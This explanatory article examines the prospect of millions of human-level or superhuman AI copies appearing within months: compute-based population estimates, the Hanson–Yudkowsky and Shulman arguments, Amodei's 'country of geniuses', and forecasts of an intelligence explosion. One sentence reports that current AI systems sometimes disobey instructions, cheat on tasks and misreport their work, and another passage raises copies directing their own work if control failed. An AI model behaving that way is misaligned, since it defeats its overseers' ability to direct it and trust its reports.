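# Many Copies of Human-Level or Superhuman Minds Appearing in a Short Period

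## The scenario and the ideas behind it

The scenario is a thought experiment that begins with an AI system able to do a skilled person's work, or at least the part that can be done from home at a computer. Its developer can run a great many copies at once, so a workforce that human societies would need decades to raise and educate could appear within months. People who take the premise seriously disagree sharply about what would happen next. Some expect the new workforce to build better AI and set off a burst of progress, while others expect it to be held back by scarce chips, slow experiments and slow-moving institutions.

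### From one model to many copies

A trained AI model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, which the developer's computers adjusted during training until the model performed well. A computer that loads the file and gives the model a task is running one copy, or instance, of the model, and other computers can load the same file at the same time. The copies start out identical, then diverge as each works on its own task and builds up its own record of what it has done.

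Copying the file costs almost nothing. The expense is in computing power, or compute. Training compute is used to make a model, and inference compute is used to run copies of the finished one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by 22 researchers from universities, AI companies and policy institutes, reports that a training run can currently last three months or more. Running one copy for an afternoon takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk on his blog Cold Takes, compares this to Microsoft Windows, which Microsoft spent a great deal to develop but one person can run for very little.

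The comparison with Windows leaves out the fact that the chips used to train an AI model can also run it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model takes as much computation as running one copy for a million years, and that the developer's chips finish training in three months. The same chips could then do a million copy-years of work every three months, so they could run four million copies at once. The population on the first day therefore depends on how much computation training takes relative to running a copy, and published estimates for a first human-level system range from millions of copies to several hundred million. No developer would use every chip for the copies, since customers, experiments and the next training run need chips too, but even a small share of the chips would run enough copies to form a large workforce.

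### Number, speed and quality

Such a population could outdo a human workforce in three ways that people often fail to distinguish. There could be more copies than there are human workers, each copy could work faster than a person, and each could be better at the work, finding solutions that no person would have found in any amount of time.

The same chips can be used to run more copies of a mind or to run each copy faster, and for many jobs the choice makes little difference. Ten copies at human speed and one copy at ten times human speed would finish the same amount of routine coding in a day. Speed helps more when each step depends on the one before. If every lemma in a proof rests on the previous lemma, one mathematician thinking a thousand times faster could finish the proof a thousand times sooner, but a thousand mathematicians working at normal speed could not. It is harder to make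 up for lower quality with either more copies or more speed. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers could not replace one genius.

"Human-level" minds are assumed to be no more capable than skilled people, so anything startling about a population of them has to come from its number, and usually from its speed as well. Other writers had based their case on superintelligence, meaning abilities vastly beyond those of people, but Karnofsky deliberately asked what would follow if AI systems were only as capable as humans and extremely numerous. "Superhuman" minds are also more capable than people. The boundary between the two is less clear in practice because AI systems improve unevenly. As Chan and colleagues point out, they could become superhuman in mathematics or computer security long before they became superhuman in general,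 and a system that has only just reached human level at its weakest skill will probably be well past it at its strongest.

### What counts as a short period

Writers on the subject use "short period" to mean anything from a few months to a few years. The number of copies could jump at the outset, when a developer switches its chips from training the AI to running it. After that, more chips would allow more copies, but the manufacturing and construction required take years. Better software would let existing chips run more copies, and it could arrive much sooner.

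Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency about every 4.5 months, and they think the efficiency of running models may be rising faster. If the number of copies running on a fixed set of chips also doubled every 4.5 months, one million copies would become about 6 million after one year, 40 million after two years, and just over 100 million after two and a half. By comparison, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, doubling about every ten years.

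The example may understate growth because its doubling time never shortens, whereas copies could improve their own software more quickly as they multiplied. It may also overstate the number of copies, because it assumes that the developer uses every efficiency gain to run more copies of the same model. A developer might prefer fewer copies of a larger, smarter model.

### From Good's machine to brain emulations

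The oldest argument in this line of thought is about machines designing better machines, not about copying them. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones, and Good concluded that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

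Good's argument gives a reason to expect a better machine, but not by any particular date, and each improvement could still be harder to find than the one before. It also requires a machine that surpasses every human designer before the improvement can begin. Copies lower that requirement, because a developer who could run a million systems, each about as good as an ordinary human engineer, might be able to have them do the designing together.

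This version became clearer in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether AI systems could improve themselves very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts, along with contributions from two guests. Hanson worked through the case he understood best, the brain emulation, which is software that reproduces a scanned human brain closely enough that one could hold a conversation with it. Once an emulation cost less to run than a person earns, its owners would sell its labour, make as many more as they needed, and have the fastest ones improve computer chips and the emulations themselves. Hanson expected large savings early on, with further savings much harder to achieve. The world economy would settle into a faster rate of growth, as it had after the arrival of farming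 and industry.

Carl Shulman, one of the guests, replied that a project with cheap emulations would do better to run copies of its own engineers than to hire or collaborate. An emulated engineer could study an unfamiliar field at high speed, and the project could then duplicate the engineer who had learned it, which no employer of humans can do. From that point the supply of hardware would limit progress, and the supply of experts would not. Shulman described the loop with three quantities. The hardware base is h, the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run is e, and the researcher-years of work done so far are s. Then

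ds/dt = h · e(s)

Accumulated work grows at a rate equal to the number of researchers running, and it raises e, so that the same hardware runs more researchers. Shulman thought that a government that handed over its country's server farms could run many millions of copies immediately, and that this much hardware would turn slow improvement into an explosion. In the equation, however, ten times as much hardware only makes everything happen ten times sooner. Whether growth then speeds up or peters out depends on how strongly e responds to accumulated work, which no one had measured in 2008.

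Yudkowsky thought emulations alone mattered less, because copied and sped-up people would be more of the same but faster, not an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. But he did not believe that anyone could make emulations a thousand times cheaper to run without also learning how to upgrade them, so he expected the minds to improve in quality as well as in number and speed. He asked how long biological humans could expect to own and trade a population that was "smarter, much faster, and far more numerous" than they were. Hanson considered this fear of conflict poor social science.

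Hanson's later book *Age of Em* described a world of emulations in detail. Karnofsky found much of it overly specific but drew on it for *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* on Cold Takes. His digital people are simulated persons who are conscious, have human rights, can be copied like any other software, and can run faster than humans. He expected them to bring unprecedented economic growth. By the time of his 2022 post, his argument required only an AI system that could do anything a remote worker can do, rather than a simulated person. AI developers were already trying to build such systems without scanning anyone's brain. The change also matters because a trained model might not have human motives, whereas an emulation would start with those of the person it came from.

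### The country of geniuses in a datacenter

The best-known recent description comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who has unusually close knowledge of the subject and a commercial interest in it. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Such a system would be able to use a computer in every way a person can and work on its own for hours, days or weeks. The resources used to train it could run millions of copies, a figure in line with the computing clusters Amodei expected by about 2027, and the copies could work separately or together. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The definition includes all three advantages, so Amodei's scenario assumes much more than Karnofsky's, in which the population is human-level.

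Amodei puts the copies' speed at 10 to 100 times that of a human. In a footnote, he bases this on AI systems of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Larger models tend to be slower and newer chips faster, and so far the two effects had roughly cancelled out. Because the figure describes only reading and writing, a project would not necessarily finish 10 to 100 times sooner. Amodei adds that the copies may have to wait for the physical world, or for the software they are using, to respond.

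Much of the essay is about what would slow intelligence down. Amodei borrows from economics the idea that more of one input may achieve little when another is scarce. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five things that could limit intelligence in this way. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and experiments often have to follow one another. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are too few measurements to decide between theories. Some systems are chaotic, and a far greater intelligence could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and governments restrict what anyone may do. Physics sets limits that no one can get around. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways past many of these obstacles in time, and he rejects both the view that it would transform the world within days and the view that better-than-human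 intelligence would add very little. In biology, he guesses that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of major discoveries tenfold or more, an enormous gain but far smaller than the growth in the number of minds at work.

Amodei returned to the image in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He repeated the definition and asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027 and taking ten cognitive actions for every one that the rest of humanity takes. He presented this scenario to an imaginary national security adviser as a way of thinking about danger. Amodei assumes the figure of 50 million rather than deriving it, but the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (2026), a report in Fortune, presented it as a forecast for every AI cluster.

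Amodei also gave more weight to AI that builds AI in the second essay. In 2024 he dealt with it in a footnote, saying it would probably happen but would matter less than readers might imagine, because factors other than intelligence would eventually limit its effect. In 2026 he wrote that this process had already started, and that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously.

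According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems in late 2026 can complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May and did 26% of its research and development work in August with only high-level human supervision. These systems also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport what they have done. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails to solve some research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days.

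### Where the views part

People disagree mainly about four things that could happen next. A developer with millions of capable copies could sell their labour, as Hanson expected, or keep them in-house to build their successors, as Shulman expected, and much depends on which it would do first. If the copies worked on AI, their progress might keep accelerating, or each improvement might take more effort than the last. The rest of the world might change more slowly, because a new drug would still need trials and a new machine would still need a factory, however quickly they were designed. A company, a government or many competing owners could decide what the copies worked on, or the copies themselves could if control failed.

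## How many copies could run at once

Estimates of the population come from a single division:

number of worker-equivalents = computing power available to run copies ÷ computing power needed for one person's work

Stewart Hunter and Taylor set out the calculation in this form in an analysis for a 2024 course on AI governance. A worker-equivalent is one person's worth of work, so a copy that does three people's work counts as three. Nobody can measure either number for a system that does not exist yet. Some estimators have forecast how much computing power a future system would need, while others have measured today's systems and assumed that a human-level one would need about the same. Their estimates range from a few thousand to several billion, and most of the disagreement is about how much computing power one person's work would take.

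### Estimates from the training run

In a 2022 forecast on Cold Takes, Karnofsky supposed that training a human-level AI would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. He took these figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who had used biology, especially the human brain, to estimate how much computation such an AI would need. Dividing the training figure by the running figure gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years. A developer could therefore run 300 million copies for a year each with as much computation as it had used for training. That many copies would be over a thousand times the staff of Google and about 6% of the world's five billion people of working age. If training had taken three months, the same chips could run more than a billion copies at once.

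Both inputs were guesses about a system Karnofsky imagined arriving around 2036. He assumed that running it would take a tenth of the computation in Cotra's central estimate, and using her figure with the same training run would cut the population to 30 million. He thought that adopting all her central figures would strengthen his point but move the date later. *How large of an army could you make with the first ‘human-level’ AGIs?*, an online post, interpreted Cotra's report very differently. It assumed 10¹⁷ operations for each second of thought, a thousand times Karnofsky's figure, but still estimated that about a million copies could run in 2050, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person.

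Since 2022, the expected date has become earlier and the expected training run smaller. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI systems complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The projections that Stewart Hunter and Taylor used put the largest training run of 2028 at about 1.6 × 10²⁸ operations, far below 10³⁰. By Karnofsky's figure for the computation each copy needs, that many operations would run about 5 million copies for a year.

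The computation used to train a language model is enough to run many copies of it. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a useful approximation in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Training takes computation roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the number of tokens it reads, while writing one token takes computation proportional to its size alone. Because size affects both equally, a developer who uses as much computation again as training took can have the model write as many tokens as it read, within a small factor. For a model of GPT-4's generation, that is about 10 trillion tokens.

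*Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that a larger training run also makes it possible to run more copies. Developers who scale up training tenfold typically make the model about three times larger and train it on about three times as much text. Each token then takes three times as much computation to generate, but the developers have ten times as much computation available, so they can generate about three times as many tokens.

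This pattern might not hold, and Stewart Hunter and Taylor's estimates vary widely depending on whether it does. They took a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, which they considered possible by 2030, and counted one worker for every 13 or so tokens generated per second. This gave about 6 billion workers if the computation needed per token stayed at its 2024 level, but about 8,000 if it rose in proportion to training compute, an assumption they found hard to justify. A third calculation, which assumed that each worker needed as much computation as a human brain, gave 22 million. They concluded that the first population would probably be between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions, with most of their methods pointing to the upper part of that range.

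### Estimates from tokens

Capable AI systems now exist, so estimators can start from what the systems write and how much they must write to finish a job. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, did this for OpenAI and its model GPT-5 in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025).

Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens OpenAI could produce. It used press reports to estimate that the chips OpenAI used for running models were equivalent to 480,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard measure. At full speed, an H100 performs 1,979 trillion low-precision operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. In practice, chips running a language model may achieve only 5 to 30% of that, partly because they have to wait for data from memory. Epoch AI therefore estimated that all the chips together could perform about 10²⁵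 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, so OpenAI could produce somewhere between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day.

A second calculation started from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that would be 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter for companies that use the models through their own software would bring OpenAI's total to 20 trillion a day. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion. That figure is at least plausible, since Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day.

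Deciding how many tokens make up a day's work is harder. Epoch AI tried a comparison with human thought, which runs at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would equal the daily work of about 80 million people. But this treats a token of GPT-5's output as equal to a token of human thought, and GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a human to translate a passage and many more for some other tasks.

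The other method starts from the number of tokens GPT-5 used on real tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave GPT-5 software tasks and recorded how long people took to do the same ones. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's daily output would match the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people. This method suits the question better because it counts the tokens used to finish work, but it covers only software tasks that the model could already do.

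Epoch AI's final estimate, which draws on both methods, has a median of 7 million and a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

By these figures, a worker-equivalent of GPT-5 needs between about 3 × 10¹² and 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second over a working day on METR's tasks, so Karnofsky's guess of 10¹⁴ was reasonable and, if anything, a little high. If matching a person instead takes 10¹⁵ operations per second around the clock, as some researchers estimate for the brain, the chips that Epoch AI counted could support a much smaller population of about 100,000 workers. However, nobody knows the brain's figure to within a factor of ten, and a computer need not work the way the brain does. For tasks that AI systems already do, directly counting the tokens they use is more informative.

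### The estimate for AI researchers

Chan and colleagues applied the token method to AI research in September 2026. They credited OpenAI with enough inference compute to produce on the order of 10¹³ tokens a day. For the amount of work in a researcher's day, they used a benchmark of AI research tasks on which models wrote an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The sum is then

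10¹³ tokens a day ÷ 5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

or 20 million. They allowed for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million.

The weak point of the estimate is the figure of 500,000 tokens, which is how much the models wrote in the time available. The estimate holds only if such a run is worth as much as a researcher's day. It also holds only if an AI system as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems, a condition Chan and colleagues state explicitly. The table keeps OpenAI's supply of tokens fixed and varies the number needed to match a researcher's day. The last row goes beyond Chan and colleagues' range, and the last column shows the result if customers keep nine tenths of the chips.

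| Tokens per researcher-day | Researchers, using all inference compute | Researchers, using one tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 200 million | 20 million |
| 500,000 | 20 million | 2 million |
| 5 million | 2 million | 200,000 |
| 50 million | 200,000 | 20,000 |

Chan and colleagues' central estimate is fairly close to Epoch AI's, but the agreement is weak evidence that either is right. They followed Epoch's method and applied it to the same company, so an error in the method would affect both estimates.

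### Newer figures for the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) revised the earlier chip count, putting OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with roughly half used for inference. This inference compute is 1.8 times the earlier estimate, which would raise the median from 7 million workers to nearly 13 million if nothing else had changed. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and another year at that rate would bring the number of workers to about 50 million by the end of 2026.

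The explorer also covers Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, which together with OpenAI had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the other four also used half of theirs for inference, the five companies could have supported about 45 million workers by the same method. These updates change only the supply of computing power. Newer models may use more computation per token than GPT-5, or fewer tokens per task, and either could change the estimate more than the additional chips do.

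*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), from the personal blog 01.me, gives a lower estimate of 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026, allowing each one 57.6 million tokens a month. Over twenty working days that is nearly 3 million tokens a day, well within the range that Epoch AI took from METR's tasks, so the number of tokens allowed for a day's work cannot explain the gap. But one of the blog's three methods calculates how many workers could be bought with the $90 billion a year that customers were paying for AI services. That measures the workforce customers were already paying for, which could be much smaller than the one the chips could support.

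### If human-level systems are expensive to run

The main objection to all the large estimates is that the first human-level system might need far more compute to run than the systems people have measured. A developer can make an AI system more capable by training a larger model or by letting the model think for longer about each task. In research that Ord cites, ten times more thinking often improved performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in training compute. Unlike the extra training, the extra thinking has to be repeated for every task. Ord points out that if the first human-level system needed 100 times more thinking per task, the same chips could handle only 1% as many tasks at once.

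He also expects that such a system might at first cost more than the human labour it could replace. Its owner would then lack the profits that Karnofsky had supposed would pay for renting more chips and running more copies, and researchers would have some time to study the system before it changed the world. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post from January 2025, applies this point to Karnofsky's estimate. OpenAI's o3 model cost about $3,000 per task in its most expensive setting. If the first human-level systems cost as much, the post argues, the sudden appearance of several hundred million copies becomes much less plausible.

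Ord's later paper, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, uses METR's results to estimate the cost of an hour's work by an AI model, and compares it with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. The estimates combine what each model cost to run with its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At the task length where each model was cheapest, costs ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3. Costs rose steeply as the models approached their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. On the longest tasks it could complete half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour.

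Epoch AI used a price of $10 per million tokens for GPT-5. At that price, $120 an hour would buy 96 million tokens over an eight-hour day, and OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens would support only about 200,000 workers. The conversion is rough. Ord suspected that METR had overestimated the cost of OpenAI's models, perhaps several times over, and if the true cost was a fifth as high, the tokens would support about a million workers. His data also cover only a handful of models. Even so, they make it unsafe to assume that a system's hourly cost will be the same for a month's work as for a short task.

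The high cost might not last long. Chan and colleagues cite research finding that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because hardware became cheaper. If prices kept falling at those rates, a hundredfold cost penalty would disappear within eight months to just over two years.

Developers may also be able to train a model to quickly reach answers that it once needed a long time to work out. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind repeatedly trained the program's network to predict the moves the program would choose after a long search, and the finished network played at about the level of a human professional without searching. Ord thinks the same approach might work for language models, but he is unsure to what extent.

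The objection is therefore strongest against a population of hundreds of millions on the first day, and much weaker against one just large enough to matter in AI research. About 10,000 people, not all of them researchers, work at the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Chan and colleagues' 10¹³ tokens a day would support as few as 10,000 copies working as researchers only if each needed a billion tokens a day, 2,000 times their central figure. At GPT-5's price, each copy would then cost $10,000 a day, roughly ten times what Ord's human engineer earns.

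### From worker-equivalents to a workforce

Epoch AI's figure of 7 million measures how much work OpenAI's chips could do on tasks that AI systems can already perform. It does not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees, because people do many things that GPT-5 could not do with any amount of computing power. As AI systems learn to do more of what people do, the figure will come closer to the number of workers they could replace.

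The copies would also have to share the chips with research experiments and with customers, of whom OpenAI has around a billion. But a developer could look for more chips elsewhere, since the leading companies use less than half of the world's AI chips. Karnofsky expected copies that earned a professional's income to pay for renting many more chips, and he thought the population of copies could grow into the billions this way.

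The number of copies could be smaller than the number of workers they match. Epoch AI divides a full day's output by the tokens in an eight-hour working day, so a copy running around the clock at human speed counts as three workers. Its 7 million workers would therefore be about 2.3 million copies. At 100 times human speed, the top of Amodei's range, 23,000 copies would do the same amount of work.

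If these 7 million AI workers were spread across the world economy, there would be about one for every 700 people of working age. caseymilkweed's blog post *Compute as People* similarly estimates that existing chips could replace only about 1% of the world's knowledge workers, even if AI systems could do every white-collar task. Epoch AI considers 7 million too few to drive explosive economic growth, even if each could fully replace a person. If they all worked at the frontier developers, however, they would outnumber human employees by about 700 to one.

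## The view that the copies would build better AI first and progress would leap

Some people expect developers to put the first capable copies to work on AI research. The copies would build better AI, giving the developers a larger and more able workforce, and the rest of science and industry would then speed up too. For this to happen, the copies would have to differ from earlier labour-saving machines, and their owners would have to prefer AI research to more ordinary ways of making money.

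### Copying the worker as well as the tool

Carl Shulman, who wrote the equation for emulated researchers in the 2008 debate, explained in a 2024 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, that AI skills can be copied, while each person has to learn them through years of education and practice. A factory that buys a better machine still has to wait as long as before for someone to learn to operate it. A developer trains an AI system once, on many thousands of chips, and then copies the trained mind onto as many computers as it has.

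Shulman also used this difference to explain why computers have not already transformed economic growth. Machines took over the jobs of people who did arithmetic by hand and now do billions of times as much of it, but the economy has not grown in proportion because production needs many things besides arithmetic. Historically, each doubling of computing power raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. But when a country's population doubles, its output tends to double or more once it has built the extra factories and equipment, because the new people can do every kind of work. Shulman expects adding computing power to become more like adding people as AI systems learn to do more jobs.

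Improvements would also reach the whole workforce at once. In an earlier interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023), Shulman said that a new chip design helps only with chips made from then on, whereas a developer can install better AI software on every chip it already owns. Training a new model may take months, but once it is ready, it can replace every copy of the old one much faster than a human profession could retrain all its members.

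Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without causing explosive progress. Chan and colleagues think AI could be different because AI systems would do much more of the work of producing their successors. Shulman illustrated a weak feedback loop with an office machine that makes people 0.1% more productive, including the people who design the next model. He thinks the loop becomes important when AI contributes about as much to research as people do. In 2023 he estimated that software progress was doubling effective compute every eight months. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for efficiency, so software that needs half as much computation for the same result doubles it. If AI systems doubled the researchers' output, the next doubling might take only four months, and the AI systems it produced would contribute even more to the one after.

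This could begin before AI systems match people at everything. Shulman suggested that developers could make up for weaker systems by running them in huge numbers, with thousands of copies doing the work of one researcher. They could have a model answer the same question many times and take the most common answer. They could also have it do work that no company would assign to its employees, such as writing a billion programming exercises, with automatic tests, for its successor to practise on.

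A system that matched a good researcher in every respect could also work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as an employee, and would have read far more than a person could in a lifetime. Shulman concluded that an intelligence explosion would be well under way by the time such a system existed. On his account, the thought experiment starts quite late in the process, with a human-level mind that someone then copies.

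Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems did all AI research, efficiency gains at today's pace would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold in months or years. The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much. They base the estimate on the falling price of running AI models. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, so a workforce confined to a fixed set of chips would grow more slowly than they estimate.

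They also ask what would happen if there were a tenth as many AI researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast, and answer that progress would probably slow dramatically. That is a good reason to think researchers matter, but a field could be slowed badly by losing nine tenths of its people and still gain much less from having ten times as many. How much a larger workforce would speed up progress depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

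### Why AI research would come first

A developer with a million copies could have them practise law, design drugs or write software for customers, but Chan and colleagues give several reasons why AI research may be automated before most other work. Researchers do nearly all of it on computers, and they can often measure success clearly, for example by how much computation a model needs to reach a given score. AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's and have unmatched data on how they do it. Any company that automated AI research would also gain a large advantage over its competitors.

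On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman emphasised that an AI system can learn this kind of work quickly. It can write a program, run it, see what went wrong and try again, without the expense and danger of learning to drive on a real road. Experience also matters less in a field where the most important techniques may be only a year old. Many copies could practise a new technique at once and soon have more experience of it than any person.

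The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that research would give such quick feedback, since testing a single idea might require a $10 million training run. Shulman agreed that experiments on very large models would be expensive, but he expected AI systems to learn on small networks and on short mathematical and programming problems, then apply what they learned to larger ones.

It is uncertain whether the skills would carry over that well, but some evidence is encouraging. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems are already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. An automated system has also come up with research ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can have somewhat lower standards than the main conference.

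Unlike other work the copies could do, AI research also increases how much research they can do next. Software that halves the computation needed for a task lets the same chips do twice as much research, whereas a better drug does not give its inventor more chemists. The AI developer can sell the better software to customers and also use it to make the next improvement.

Shulman expected the copies to work first on whatever would bring the highest returns. He thought this would be software, because improvements could go straight onto existing chips. New chip designs would come next, since the first chips would take a few months to make. Robots, factories and power plants would take longer.

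### What the copies could earn

Shulman's economic argument starts by comparing the price of a chip with the wages of the people whose work it might do. When he spoke to 80,000 Hours, an H100 chip cost about $30,000, and he thought its computing power was close to that of a human brain. If good enough software let one such chip do the work of a professional who earns $100 an hour, as millions of Americans do, it would earn back its price in 300 hours, or less than two weeks of continuous work, and bring in $876,000 over a year.

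Some labour is much more expensive, and Shulman gave senior executives, financiers and newly hired researchers at OpenAI as examples of people who could earn more than $1,000 an hour. A chip that did their work would pay for itself in 30 hours. Chip owners would therefore have a strong reason to use their chips for the scarcest and best-paid work first, and AI research is near the top of that list. The introduction to the interview describes the supply of outstanding AI researchers quickly rising from 10,000 to 10 million or more.

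The argument still holds if the first copies are expensive to run. Ord estimated that o3 cost $350 an hour on its longest tasks. At that price, a copy would be too expensive to replace a software engineer but much cheaper than a researcher earning $1,000 an hour. High running costs would reduce the number of copies, but a larger share of them could end up working on AI research.

However, salaries reflect what another researcher is worth when there are only about 10,000. If there were 10 million, many would duplicate each other's work or wait for chips to run their experiments, and another researcher might be worth very little. At some point a developer would earn more by hiring out its copies. It might keep them on research longer if it thought a small lead over its competitors would grow into a large one.

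The few researchers who have been asked disagree about whether AI companies would release models that could contribute meaningfully to AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) put the question to 25 researchers in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models for their own use, four expected a public release, and six gave more mixed answers. The paper's abstract, however, says that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use.

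Those who expected secrecy often said that a public release would help competitors or use up computing power the company needed for its own research. One suggested that $100,000 of computing power might buy research that would cost $1 million in salaries. But a startup founder pointed out that the companies need to raise about another $20 billion every year, and that investors want to see growing revenue. A researcher at a frontier developer thought there was more to gain from selling AI to customers who know their own industries far better than an AI company does.

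A company could also sell a smaller, cheaper model and keep the best one for its researchers. The economic argument therefore makes it likely that a large share of the copies, though probably not all, would work on AI.

### A century of progress in a decade

The best-known prediction of what would follow is in MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI that could replace human researchers would probably produce a hundred years of technological progress, at the average pace of the past century, in less than ten years. They count scientific and intellectual advances as part of that progress, as well as new machines.

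Their argument is about how fast research effort grows, which is currently less than 5% a year worldwide. They estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people, because developers are buying more chips and making their models more capable and more efficient. AI's growth barely affects total research effort while AI does a tiny part of it, but once AI's share rivals that of people, the total grows at close to AI's rate.

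Suppose, with invented starting values, that people do 100 units of research a year and AI does one. If AI's contribution grows tenfold every year while the human contribution stays the same, the total rises from 101 to 110 after one year, which few people would notice. It reaches 200 after two years and 1,100 after three, almost 11 times the starting total. Human research growing at 5% a year would take nearly 50 years to increase that much.

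Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that effective compute grows tenfold a year. They combine three trends, following Leopold Aschenbrenner, who published one of the bolder forecasts of AI progress in 2024. Each year, the computing power that a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and software improvements cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. Multiplying these gives about 11, which they round down to 10. After a decade of such growth, there would be enough effective compute to run ten billion copies for every one running today, more than the number of people on Earth.

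Spending cannot grow 2.5-fold a year for very long. Without that growth, Genewein and colleagues estimate, better hardware and software would still cut the cost of the same AI work at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. AI's contribution in the invented example would reach 1,000 units in five years instead of three, so the surge in research effort does not depend on the most aggressive estimate.

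It is much less certain that more effort would lead to more discoveries. The example treats a unit of AI research as a perfect substitute for a unit of human research, which would be true only if AI could do every part of the work. Eleven times the effort might also produce much less than 11 times the progress. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether AI capabilities would grow in proportion to effective compute or whether each step would require a much larger increase than the last. If each step required ten times as much effective compute as the last, even tenfold annual growth would produce only one step a year.

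MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some fields to speed up much more than others. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology would benefit most, because researchers can make progress in them through reasoning or simulation. Particle physics and drug development would benefit less, because their experiments are slow or expensive. A century of progress in a decade is therefore an overall figure, and some fields could fall well short of it. Amodei guesses that AI could speed up major discoveries in biology tenfold or more, which would match that pace in one of the harder fields.

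To show how disorienting such a decade would be, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts would land on the Moon in mid-1929. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic bomb test, and the Second World War would last about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis would be over in 31 hours, with President Kennedy taking 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. Human thought would not speed up to match, so they suggest the decade would feel like living through the last century at its actual pace but being awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

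### From servers to factories

Most of this progress would begin on computers, and Shulman has probably done more than anyone else to describe how it could reach the physical world. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected the copies to start with machines that computers can already control, such as cars and industrial robots. Robots would soon be in short supply, because manufacturers make only a few hundred thousand industrial robots a year. At first, people could do the physical work that the available robots couldn't cover. A worker wearing a headset connected to a smartphone could do an unfamiliar job while an AI system watched through the camera and explained each movement.

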